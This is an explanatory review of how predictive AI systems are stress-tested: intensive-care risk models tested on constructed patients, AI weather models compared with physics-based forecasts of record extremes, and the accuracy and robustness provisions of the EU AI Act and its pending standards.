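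Changing several variables together can be more realistic if the tester follows the pattern of a known disease, such as high systolic and diastolic pressure in hypertension. But Pias and colleagues drew the values for their test with six vital signs at random from the critical ranges. If they drew each value independently and uniformly, the diastolic pressure is higher than the systolic in a third of the patients with low values, which is impossible by definition. The correct output is easier to decide for this test, because hardly any doctor would call a patient with six critical vital signs safe.

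A gradient search lets the model determine the changes. It starts from a healthy record $x$ and repeatedly computes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, G,$$

where $G$ is the direction that most increases the model's error and $\alpha$ is the step size. Attacks on image classifiers work in much the same way, but they keep the change small so that the correct label stays the same. Here the tester wants the healthy patient to become a critically ill one.

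For a patient labelled as a survivor, a larger error means a higher predicted risk, so the search moves towards patients whom the model already rates as riskier. The search gives no guidance about an input that has no effect on the output, because the gradient for that input is zero. It can also reach impossible values. In Pias's tables, three searches ended at an oxygen saturation of 0 percent, where three copies of the LSTM still predicted a risk of 0.15 or less. An expert has to decide the correct output, and experts disagree. For one patient with a falling temperature, one doctor estimated the risk of death at 90 percent and another at 40 percent.

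Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead of the most extreme input. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The tester needs a simulator in which chance events, such as a pilot's late response, have known probabilities. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, chooses these events step by step. It earns a reward if the aircraft nearly collide, and a larger one if the events it chose are likely. If the events $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are independent, it looks for the path to a near collision with the largest value of

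$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t).$$

Suppose one path needs a single event with a probability of one in a million, and another needs four events, each with a probability of one in 20. The second path has a probability of one in 160,000, so the program ranks it higher, although none of its events looks alarming by itself.

The search found several categories of near collision. The researchers reported these to the ACAS X team, and their results became part of the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars, using a neural network to guide the search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the method produced more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods.

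The probabilities rule out impossible combinations, such as a diastolic pressure above the systolic, which would have a probability of zero. But a hospital would first need a model of how all the vital signs change together in very ill patients, and it has few such patients to build one from. Deciding the correct output is also harder than in aviation, because a wrong risk estimate doesn't show up in a simulator the way a near collision does.

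A variant called differential adaptive stress testing partly avoids this problem by testing one system relative to another. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X with the older system TCAS. A hospital could similarly search for likely patient cases in which its existing alarm rules give a warning but a new model does not.

### Constructed patients and real ones

One objection to the hospital study is that its test patients were not real. A real patient with a temperature of 42 degrees for two days would have other abnormal readings, and those might trigger the warning.

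One reply is that Pias and colleagues asked two doctors to estimate the risk for 18 of the constructed patients. For a patient with a systolic pressure of 52, a glucose level of 22 and an oxygen saturation of 34 percent, the doctors put the risk of death at 75 and 95 percent, while the LSTM predicted 8 percent. The doctors' estimates support the labels of those 18 patients, but the study used 177,507 constructed patients, all but 12 of them variations on the same five survivors.

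Another option is a metamorphic test that checks only whether the predicted risk rises when a patient's condition worsens, regardless of the exact risk value. When six vital signs moved into their high critical ranges, the channel-wise LSTM's estimate rose for over 90 percent of patients and the LSTM's for two thirds. The logistic regression's estimate fell for every patient. On the coma scale, the channel-wise LSTM estimated the risk at 0.01 for a patient with no movement response and 0.58 for an otherwise identical patient with a better response, so at least one estimate must be wrong.

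A model can pass a direction test even if its predicted risk rises too little to matter. The channel-wise LSTM gave a warning for only 40 percent of the patients with six high values. The patients used in a direction test must also still be plausible.

Checking the direction does avoid a problem with the study's labels. Pias and colleagues changed some breast cancer patients' grade to 4, the fastest-growing kind, and labelled almost all of them as people who should die within five years. But only 21 percent of the real grade 4 patients in their data (640 of 3,002) died within that time. The model gives a warning when the predicted chance of survival is below 71 percent. The average grade 4 patient has a 79 percent chance of survival, so a well-calibrated model would give no warning for that patient.

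The best way to confirm the fault is to test the model on real patients with extreme values, and those results are less alarming. Among the 65 held-out patients with critically high glucose, the ordinary LSTM flagged 73 percent of those who died, compared with 55 percent of those who died with normal glucose. (The dissertation's text counts all 65 as deaths, but the figures in its table fit 15 deaths and 50 survivors.) In the constructed glucose test, the same model flagged no critical patients. The real patients probably had other signs of illness that the constructed ones lacked.

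The death rate among these 65 patients was 23 percent, just above the 22 percent warning threshold. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have given many of them only a moderate risk. Some may have had extreme values only briefly, whereas the constructed patients had them for 48 hours. Hospitals also treat such patients, so the records show outcomes with treatment.

The constructed patients show that some vital signs have almost no effect on the models' output when they change alone, but not how many real patients the models would miss. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) states that most of the models "cannot recognize critical health events", which is a stronger claim than the glucose results support. Only two real patients had critically low glucose, so the constructed cases are almost the only evidence for that condition.

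### Retraining the models

Pias and colleagues first tried two standard remedies for rare outcomes. In some runs they added artificial deaths, generated from the real ones, to the training data, and in others they gave the real deaths more weight. The new models still responded too little, and in some tests less than before. Pias and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of deaths in the training set, since both remedies depend on those deaths.

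In the dissertation, Pias instead added medical knowledge to the training objective. For each vital sign, a U-shaped curve gives an expected risk,

$$u = a z^2 + b,$$

where $z$ is the distance from the healthy value in standard deviations. Training then penalises the squared difference between the model's estimate and $u$. In the dissertation's example, $a$ is 0.01, $b$ is 0.1 and a glucose level of 300 is 4.75 standard deviations too high, which gives an expected risk of 0.33. A monotonic constraint, which forces the risk to rise in one direction only, would suit the coma scale but not glucose or temperature.

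| Result | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on held-out patients | 85% | 77% |
| Held-out deaths flagged | 58% | 65% |
| Held-out warnings that were correct | 40% | 26% |
| Constructed patients with critical glucose flagged | 0% | 94% |
| Constructed patients with critical systolic pressure flagged | 8% | 97% |
| Real patients with critically high glucose who died, flagged | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
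| Real patients with critically high glucose who survived, flagged | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

The gains on constructed patients are unsurprising, because the penalty trains the model to follow nearly the same rule used to label the test cases. Among 65 real patients with critically high glucose, the new model flagged 63, including all 15 who died. A simple alarm at a glucose level of 250 would have done as well. Pias argues that in intensive care, missing a patient can be far worse than raising a false alarm. That is true of any single case, but nurses who get about three false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore them.

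Pias also averaged the output of a sepsis model with a score based on medical rules. With equal weights, the combination caught 75 percent of sepsis cases, up from 71 percent, but the share of warnings that were correct fell from 71 to 26 percent. Among 3,956 test patients, it caught about 11 more cases and raised more than 500 additional false alarms.

Pias and colleagues suggest applying fixed rules first, so that the model is never used on patients with obviously dangerous readings. This would not change the model's accuracy on other patients, though they expect such rules to take a lot of manual work.

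*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, a 2026 study of other intensive care models, describes a time-to-discharge model that reacts only weakly to any input. The study's mortality model responded strongly to at least one real patient, estimating a 95 percent risk of death for someone who later died. It based this estimate mainly on a fall in mean blood pressure from 75 to 52, worsening oxygen uptake and treatment with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers chose this patient as an illustration, so the case doesn't show how often the model responds this well. Doctors had also already recognised the danger, since they were giving the patient norepinephrine.

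## Record-breaking events in AI weather forecasts

Real weather is a harder test than constructed patient records, because forecasters soon learn what happened, however extreme it was. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any recorded in the same place and calendar month over 39 years. The AI models mostly outperformed the leading physics-based model across all weather, but did worse than it on the record-breaking events.

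The three AI models in the main comparison, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, are neural networks trained on past weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeat this step until the forecast reaches ten days. HRES, the physics-based high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move.

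### How Zhang and colleagues define a record

The records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Its grid cells measure a quarter of a degree, about 28 kilometres at the equator. For grid cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017,

$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \,\in\, 1979\text{–}2017,\; t \,\in\, m} x_{s,t},$$

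where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature in the cell at time $t$. Wind records use wind speed instead, and cold records use the minimum. Those years are also the training period of nearly all the AI models. An observation from a later test year breaks the record if it exceeds $r_{s,m}$ for its own cell and month.

The test covers 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica at midnight and noon UTC, which gives about 179 million observations each of temperature and wind for 2020. These include 162,751 heat records (about one in every 1,100 temperature observations), 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

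Some of these records are not extreme weather, since a mild afternoon can break a January record. Zhang and colleagues also did not update a record after it was broken, so a week-long heatwave across a thousand grid cells can count as thousands of records. The number of independent events is therefore far smaller than 162,751. South America, Southeast Asia and Australia had few or no records, probably because it is not afternoon there at 00:00 or 12:00 UTC. When the researchers used 06:00 and 18:00 UTC instead, more records appeared in these regions and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

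### The ranking on all weather and on records

Over all land data for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had a lower root mean square error than HRES for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the weather is forecast), but Pangu-Weather did not. For wind speed, all three AI models were more accurate than HRES at nearly every lead time.

HRES had the lowest error for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The result was the same for 2018, and for a stricter definition of a record that compares each day with the 31 days around it in earlier years.

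In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, but scored HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. This is common practice because it compares each model with the kind of data it was built on. As a check, they used the HRES analysis to score both HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which also start from that analysis. HRES still performed better on record-breaking events.

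The HRES analysis used in that check contained 338,235 wind records for 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5. Its finer resolution can show sharper winds than ERA5 ever did, so some of these records may reflect the difference in resolution more than unprecedented weather.

### Errors that grow with the margin

The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. If a grid cell's August record is 38 °C and the forecast stays near 38 °C, the error is about 1 °C on a 39 °C day and about 5 °C on a 43 °C day. The nearest-day model of electricity demand had a hard cap of this kind. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records, whatever the margin, and only mildly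 underestimated heat and wind records.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations let HRES extrapolate. They say this difference "likely explains" the results, but their comparison cannot establish that, because HRES and the AI models differ in much more than their use of physics.

One alternative is that the AI models' training objective makes them cautious. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, which is seldom extreme. Suppose forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$, and an ideal mean forecast $f$ explains a share $R^2$ of the variance. Among the days on which the outcome is $y$, the forecast's average error is

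$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid y] - y = -(1 - R^2)(y - \mu).$$

If August afternoons average 26 °C and $R^2$ is 0.9, the forecast is on average 1.2 °C too low on days that reach 38 °C and 1.7 °C too low on days that reach 43 °C. The error grows linearly even though the model has no cap on the temperatures it can forecast, so linear growth is weak evidence for a cap. The slope is more informative, because the error here grows by 0.1 °C for each extra degree of heat, whereas with a hard cap it would grow by a full degree.

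The operational version of GraphCast also suggests that extrapolation alone does not explain the errors. Its developers fine-tuned it on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year 2020, so the records of that year were not new to it. This leakage should have helped it, yet the operational models showed the same growing errors as the others.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases in which an extreme event occurred rewards models that predict extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose ten days look identical in advance, but one will reach a record 40 °C and the other nine will reach 30 °C. The table compares three ways of forecasting them, with expected values in the last row.

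| Forecast | Mean squared error, all ten days | Squared error, record day only |
|---|---|---|
| 31 °C every day | 9 | 81 |
| 40 °C every day | 90 | 0 |
| 40 °C on one day picked at random, 30 °C on the others | 18 | 90 |

Forecasting 40 every day is perfect on the record day but is the worst method over all ten days. Scoring only record days leaves out its nine false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and report three checks. The first is the overall error, which was similar for all the models. This rules out a model that forecasts extremes everywhere, but not one that forecasts moderately too many. Records are so rare that a model could forecast twice as many as occur with little effect on its overall error.

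The second check used precision and recall, which do account for false alarms. Each model's forecasts were shifted up or down by up to 1.5 standard deviations, and precision and recall were recorded at each setting. The shift compensates for a model whose forecasts are merely too moderate, since moving them all toward the extreme lets it predict more records. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record. This is the paper's strongest evidence that HRES's advantage doesn't come only from predicting extremes more readily, though the main version of the check again used different reference data for the two models.

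For the third check, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. They took the cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES again had the smaller error. But this selection leaves out every case in which only HRES forecast a record, which is where an excess of false alarms would show.

### Misses and false alarms in 2022

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the dilemma directly in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, scoring all four models' 2022 forecasts against the HRES analysis and using the same records from 1979 to 2017. The next table converts their rates into counts. For every 1,000 records that occurred, it gives the number that each model forecast correctly, followed by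 its false alarms, over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 caught, 990 false | 513 caught, 432 false | 377 caught, 617 false |
| GraphCast | 301 caught, 298 false | 303 caught, 178 false | 87 caught, 187 false |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 caught, 182 false | 55 caught, 41 false | 42 caught, 137 false |
| Aurora | 268 caught, 112 false | 353 caught, 101 false | 98 caught, 55 false |

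HRES correctly predicted the most records of every kind but also raised the most false alarms. It correctly predicted 230 more heat records than GraphCast and raised 692 more false alarms, about three for each extra record. A health service that considers a missed heat record ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer HRES, but an authority that would have to close schools at every warning might not.

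HRES forecast 1,521 heat records for every 1,000 that occurred and GraphCast forecast 599, so the third check would have left out at least 61 percent of HRES's heat-record forecasts in 2022.

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, they reproduced the earlier result that HRES generally had the lowest error. When they instead used a weighted squared error that counts false alarms as well as misses, HRES ranked last at longer lead times. This metric isn't neutral either, because it penalizes false alarms more than misses of the same size. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C is observed gets a penalty of 1, while forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C is observed gets a penalty of 3.

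A third metric measures how much information a model's forecasts contain, regardless of how readily the model predicts extremes. If days on which GraphCast forecasts 37 °C often reach 41 °C, a forecaster who knows this can treat 37 °C as a warning. The metric therefore replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that followed similar forecasts by the same model. By this measure, HRES was no longer consistently best, and the models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about records, with Pangu-Weather usually last.

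*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 2020 data, found that GraphCast beat HRES on this metric for every kind of monthly record tested, including rainfall. The study fitted the outcome distributions to the same data it scored, so the result describes what a model's forecasts could achieve with ideal correction. Its reference data also came from ERA5, on which GraphCast was trained.

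Biegert, Zhang and colleagues attribute HRES's success on observed records to the AI models' tendency to forecast the mean. The ten-day example suggests that this is not the full explanation. The third method in that table forecasts records exactly as often as they occur, like an ideal single run of a physics-based model, yet it does slightly worse on the record day than the constant mean. Forecasting records at the right frequency therefore doesn't help without better timing. HRES forecast too many heat records, which would help it on this score, but it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so its advantage on those probably has another source. It may have better information about the first few days, and the reference data come from its own forecasting system, which Biegert and colleagues concede slightly favours it.

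### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A cleaner way to test extrapolation is to keep the model the same and change its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for gray swans, events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They trained separate versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another left out all times when a cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5 existed anywhere in the world, and others lacked such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

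The version trained without cyclones above Category 2 could not forecast the Category 5 storms. Yet according to the study's 2024 preprint, all versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an ordinary held-out score would not have revealed which one failed on the strongest storms. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin could still forecast them there because they had learned from storms in other basins.

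This is better evidence about extrapolation than the comparison with HRES, because differences in architecture or training objective can't explain the result. However, it covers 20 storms and one model, FourCastNet, which is older than most of the models in the record studies.

The experiment is also relevant to the record study, because a record temperature in one grid cell may be ordinary elsewhere. For example, 30 °C in May would be remarkable in northern Siberia but not in Spain. Many of the 162,751 heat records were therefore beyond the training range only for their own location. If AI models can transfer what they learn between regions, as FourCastNet did with cyclones, they should forecast some of these records accurately. However, the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study still underestimated heat records on average.

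### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

AI models did forecast one local record well, the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. ERA5 shows an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The highest value for the same area in the training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead and more than 40 millimetres eight days ahead. Fuxi's five-day forecast got the timing right but stayed below 33 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

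GraphCast's forecast exceeded the local maximum by a wide margin. However, the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, up to 126 millimetres. Sun and colleagues suspected that GraphCast had learned from these storms rather than extrapolated, and called this mechanism translocation.

To test this, they limited the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area to 30 millimetres in the training data, left the Dubai data unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on the modified data. Its rainfall forecast for the flood dropped to just above 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly, and its accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

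The result supports translocation, but the experiment kept the powerful storms in the training data and falsely capped their rainfall at 30 millimetres. This would also make a model unlearn any general relation between moisture and rain that it could otherwise have used to extrapolate. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem because it removed the strong storms completely.

GraphCast also underestimated some heavy rain within its training range. For five similar storms from 2020 to 2023 with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, its five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60, although its training data included a storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to blurring. Neural networks tend to learn large patterns better than small ones, and a model that predicts intense rain in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain that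 never fell there. Fuxi's forecasts blur more at longer lead times, and its Dubai forecast rose to 44 millimetres one day ahead, so its low five-day forecast was not due only to a lack of local examples.

### Probabilistic models

Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic models, which issue a single forecast, and left out rainfall because of weaknesses in the ERA5 data. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because those models train on the same historical data. A probabilistic model produces an ensemble of many different forecasts for the same time, and the share that exceeds a record is used as the probability of breaking it.

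In the first large comparison on record heat, AI models forecast better than a physics-based model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 2022. It defined records separately for each month and hour of the day. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for record heat was 24 percent better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 percent better. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than all 50 ECMWF forecasts, while 9 to 17 percent were hotter than all of FGN's forecasts and 11 to 21 percent were hotter than all of GenCast's.

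A standard statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF forecasts from 2018 and 2019, closed part of that gap. It reduced the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member to between 9 and 16 percent. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and their Brier score was only 14 percent better than that of the uncorrected ensemble.

The choice of reference data matters even more. By this definition, ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The results above use the HRES analysis, on which both AI models had been fine-tuned. When the forecasts were evaluated against ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times.

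Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, each with its own records. FGN's Brier score was 10 percent better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble three days ahead and 19 percent better three and a half days ahead. But 50 to 52 percent of the station heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's ensemble. Some of these misses arise because the forecasts are averages over a grid cell, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one point.

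For tropical cyclones, the newer models forecast position better than strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 cyclones. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability density to the storm's true position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the HRES analysis on average. The AI models' winds remained close to those in ERA5, which understates the strongest cyclone winds. Forecasts can thus be too weak because the training data understate the winds, even for kinds of storms that are common in those data.

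Better training data may correct this. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as the usual weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model predicted track, intensity and size a day further ahead than leading operational models with the same accuracy. It can also produce ensembles of 1,000 forecasts, which capture rare events better than the usual 50. These results are for cyclones in general, so it would take another removal experiment to find out whether the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its database.

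## Accuracy and robustness requirements in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes accuracy and robustness legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts hospital patients by urgency. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or public body that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 15 contains the requirements but sets no metric or threshold. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail but have not yet finished.

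### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. One good test before release is therefore not enough if accuracy later declines. Under *Recital 74*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose includes uses the provider advertises. If a brochure recommends a triage system for children, the provider will struggle to excuse poor results on children by citing a restriction in the manual.

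Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues read this as an admission that such methods are still lacking.

Paragraph 3 is the most concrete. Providers must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the relevant accuracy metrics, in the instructions for use.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans for this. For example, a triage system that tells the nurse to triage by hand when it loses its connection to the patient records can be robust in the legal sense, even though this fallback does not make the model itself more robust.

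The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after their release. Their providers must reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a triage system flags every patient whose estimated risk of deterioration is above 5 percent. Among 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 12 would deteriorate if they had to wait. The system flags all 100, doctors treat them at once, and only 3 deteriorate. When the system retrains on these outcomes, it estimates the risk at 3 percent and stops flagging such patients, so the next 100 have to wait and 12 of them deteriorate.

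Paragraph 5 concerns cybersecurity, including inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead the model, such as an image with altered pixels. Researchers usually use "robustness" for resistance to both these attacks and unintended problems such as blur from a shaking camera, which the law covers separately in paragraph 4.

Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand. The Act doesn't set the threshold values itself.

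### When the requirements apply

The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for the rest. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. Its preamble names the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The new dates are:

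- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or education
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

A hospital triage system can belong to both groups, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use and software that guides treatment is usually also a medical device. According to the amendment's preamble, the provider of such a system should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. A cautious provider would still prepare for the earlier date.

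### What a provider gains from a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, develop these standards for the AI Act. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard complies with the law.

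The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission states in its request to the standards bodies. Following a standard is voluntary. A provider who doesn't follow one has to show by other means that her triage system's accuracy is "appropriate", and she can't be sure in advance that an authority will agree.

The first standard to complete this process, EN 18286, covers quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) announced its publication, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies as a harmonised standard. It sets out how providers should organise their work, but not how accurate or robust a system has to be.

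### The draft standards on accuracy and robustness

Until early 2026, the draft on accuracy and robustness was prEN 18229-2, the second part of a planned standard called the AI trustworthiness framework. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission, ahead of a public enquiry.

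By July, prEN 18229-2 covered a different subject. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives its title as "Transparency" and lists no part on accuracy or robustness among the major drafts. Accuracy and robustness now have separate parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from Germany's standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for Part 4, on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness. One DIN record still shows the old title above a summary of the transparency draft.

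Ongoing drafts are confidential, so the public knows little about their content. According to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the framework will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors, but the statement contains no definition, metric or threshold. An older Serbian record of the combined draft, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), also mentioned a method for adapting the general requirements to particular domains or applications. The newer statement omits this method, though the draft may still contain it.

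The timetable is tight. The quality management standard took about a year to get from its public enquiry to the Official Journal, so the enquiries on Parts 4 and 5 would have to begin by about December 2026 to meet the first deadline at the same pace. Under a temporary rule, CEN and CENELEC shorten the procedure by skipping the final vote if the enquiry succeeds (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). But according to ETUC, the enquiry on quality management drew 1,288 comments and fell short of the required approval.

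### Why "under any circumstances" cannot be tested

For now, the nearest published European document is the ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks, TR 24029-1, which CEN approved as a European technical report in December 2023. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". It only gives background on existing methods and is not a harmonised standard, although Tamponi and colleagues call it one. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

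To meet this definition, a triage system must stay as accurate when the thermometer breaks and the field is blank, when a flu epidemic fills the waiting room, and when a hospital with much older patients installs it. It is not enough that its estimate hardly changes when the thermometer shows 38.1 degrees instead of 38.0. The definition includes hardware failure, according to a note attached to it. In some of these cases the system's outputs should change a great deal, because the patients are sicker.

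Every system fails under some circumstances, so no system can pass a test against this definition. A tester can leave out hopeless cases, such as a power cut without a backup, but the definition doesn't help her decide which circumstances to include. It also doesn't say how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The test that ISO/IEC describes accepts a "sufficiently low" drop, without a figure.

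The report gives a usable procedure. The tester states the robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and then decides whether the system has met the goals. But the report's example of a well-defined goal is loose. It requires a network to be robust to inputs that differ from its training data but come from the same domain, as measured by metrics such as the root mean square error. It sets no limit on how much the inputs may differ or how large the error may be. Two testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same triage system if one used patients from a neighbouring town and the other used patients from another continent.

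Further parts of the series may fill some of these gaps. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, and Part 3, on statistical methods, was in its final ballot until 27 April 2026. Like Part 1, both concern neural networks, so they do not cover a hospital risk model based on logistic regression, although the AI Act may well apply to it.

### The argument for domain-specific standards

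Tamponi and colleagues argue that the answers to their two questions, robustness of what and robustness to what, differ from product to product. They say the relevant changes depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. A standard for all sectors can't anticipate these, so they expect it to leave providers with too much to interpret, which could lead to arbitrary tests and superficial compliance.

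They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on unattacked American images. Both teams measured the change in AUROC, but a good result in one test would be almost no evidence of a good result in the other.

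Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards that define shared terms and principles, supplemented by standards for each domain. The domain standards would list the changes likely to affect systems in that domain, with their causes and suitable countermeasures. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, where providers could contribute new methods and report their experience.

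The Commission's request partly supports them, since it allows standards to include specifications for particular domains, and the Commission expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options from which providers can choose. The medical example supports their case less than it seems to, because both networks belong to the same branch of the same domain. A standard for medical imaging would still have to let somebody who knows the product choose between testing with attacks and testing with foreign X-rays.

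### The argument for general standards

The AI Act covers exam grading, border control, credit scoring and surgical devices in one law. JRC's brief concludes that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It recommends a small number of requirements that apply to all of them and govern how providers choose metrics, set thresholds, run tests and document the evidence, with sector rules added only where necessary. According to the brief, too many requirements would be counterproductive. Separate standards for every sector would also take more time, because they would need many more experts and votes, and the committee has struggled to finish even the general standards.

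Tests fixed in a standard can also become outdated. If a standard had prescribed the usual attacks of the late 2010s, image classifiers could have passed its tests even though later attacks defeated them almost completely. In 2026, US bank supervisors replaced several specific tests they had recommended in 2011 with broader principles. Tamponi and colleagues accept that standards change more slowly than the technology and note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Their repository is meant to solve this problem, but its entries would be informative only. A provider who used a newly recommended test would therefore gain no presumption of conformity from it until the standards organisations had updated the standard and the Commission had cited the new version.

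The two positions overlap, since the JRC's brief accepts some sector rules and Tamponi and colleagues want to keep a general layer. Each sector has to set its own numbers, because a change of 8 steps in a colour value has no counterpart in a patient's blood pressure, and no committee could set one tolerance for both. But a general standard could require every provider to declare a metric, the tested changes, a tolerance and an operating range, and this requirement would not go out of date when somebody invents a better attack.

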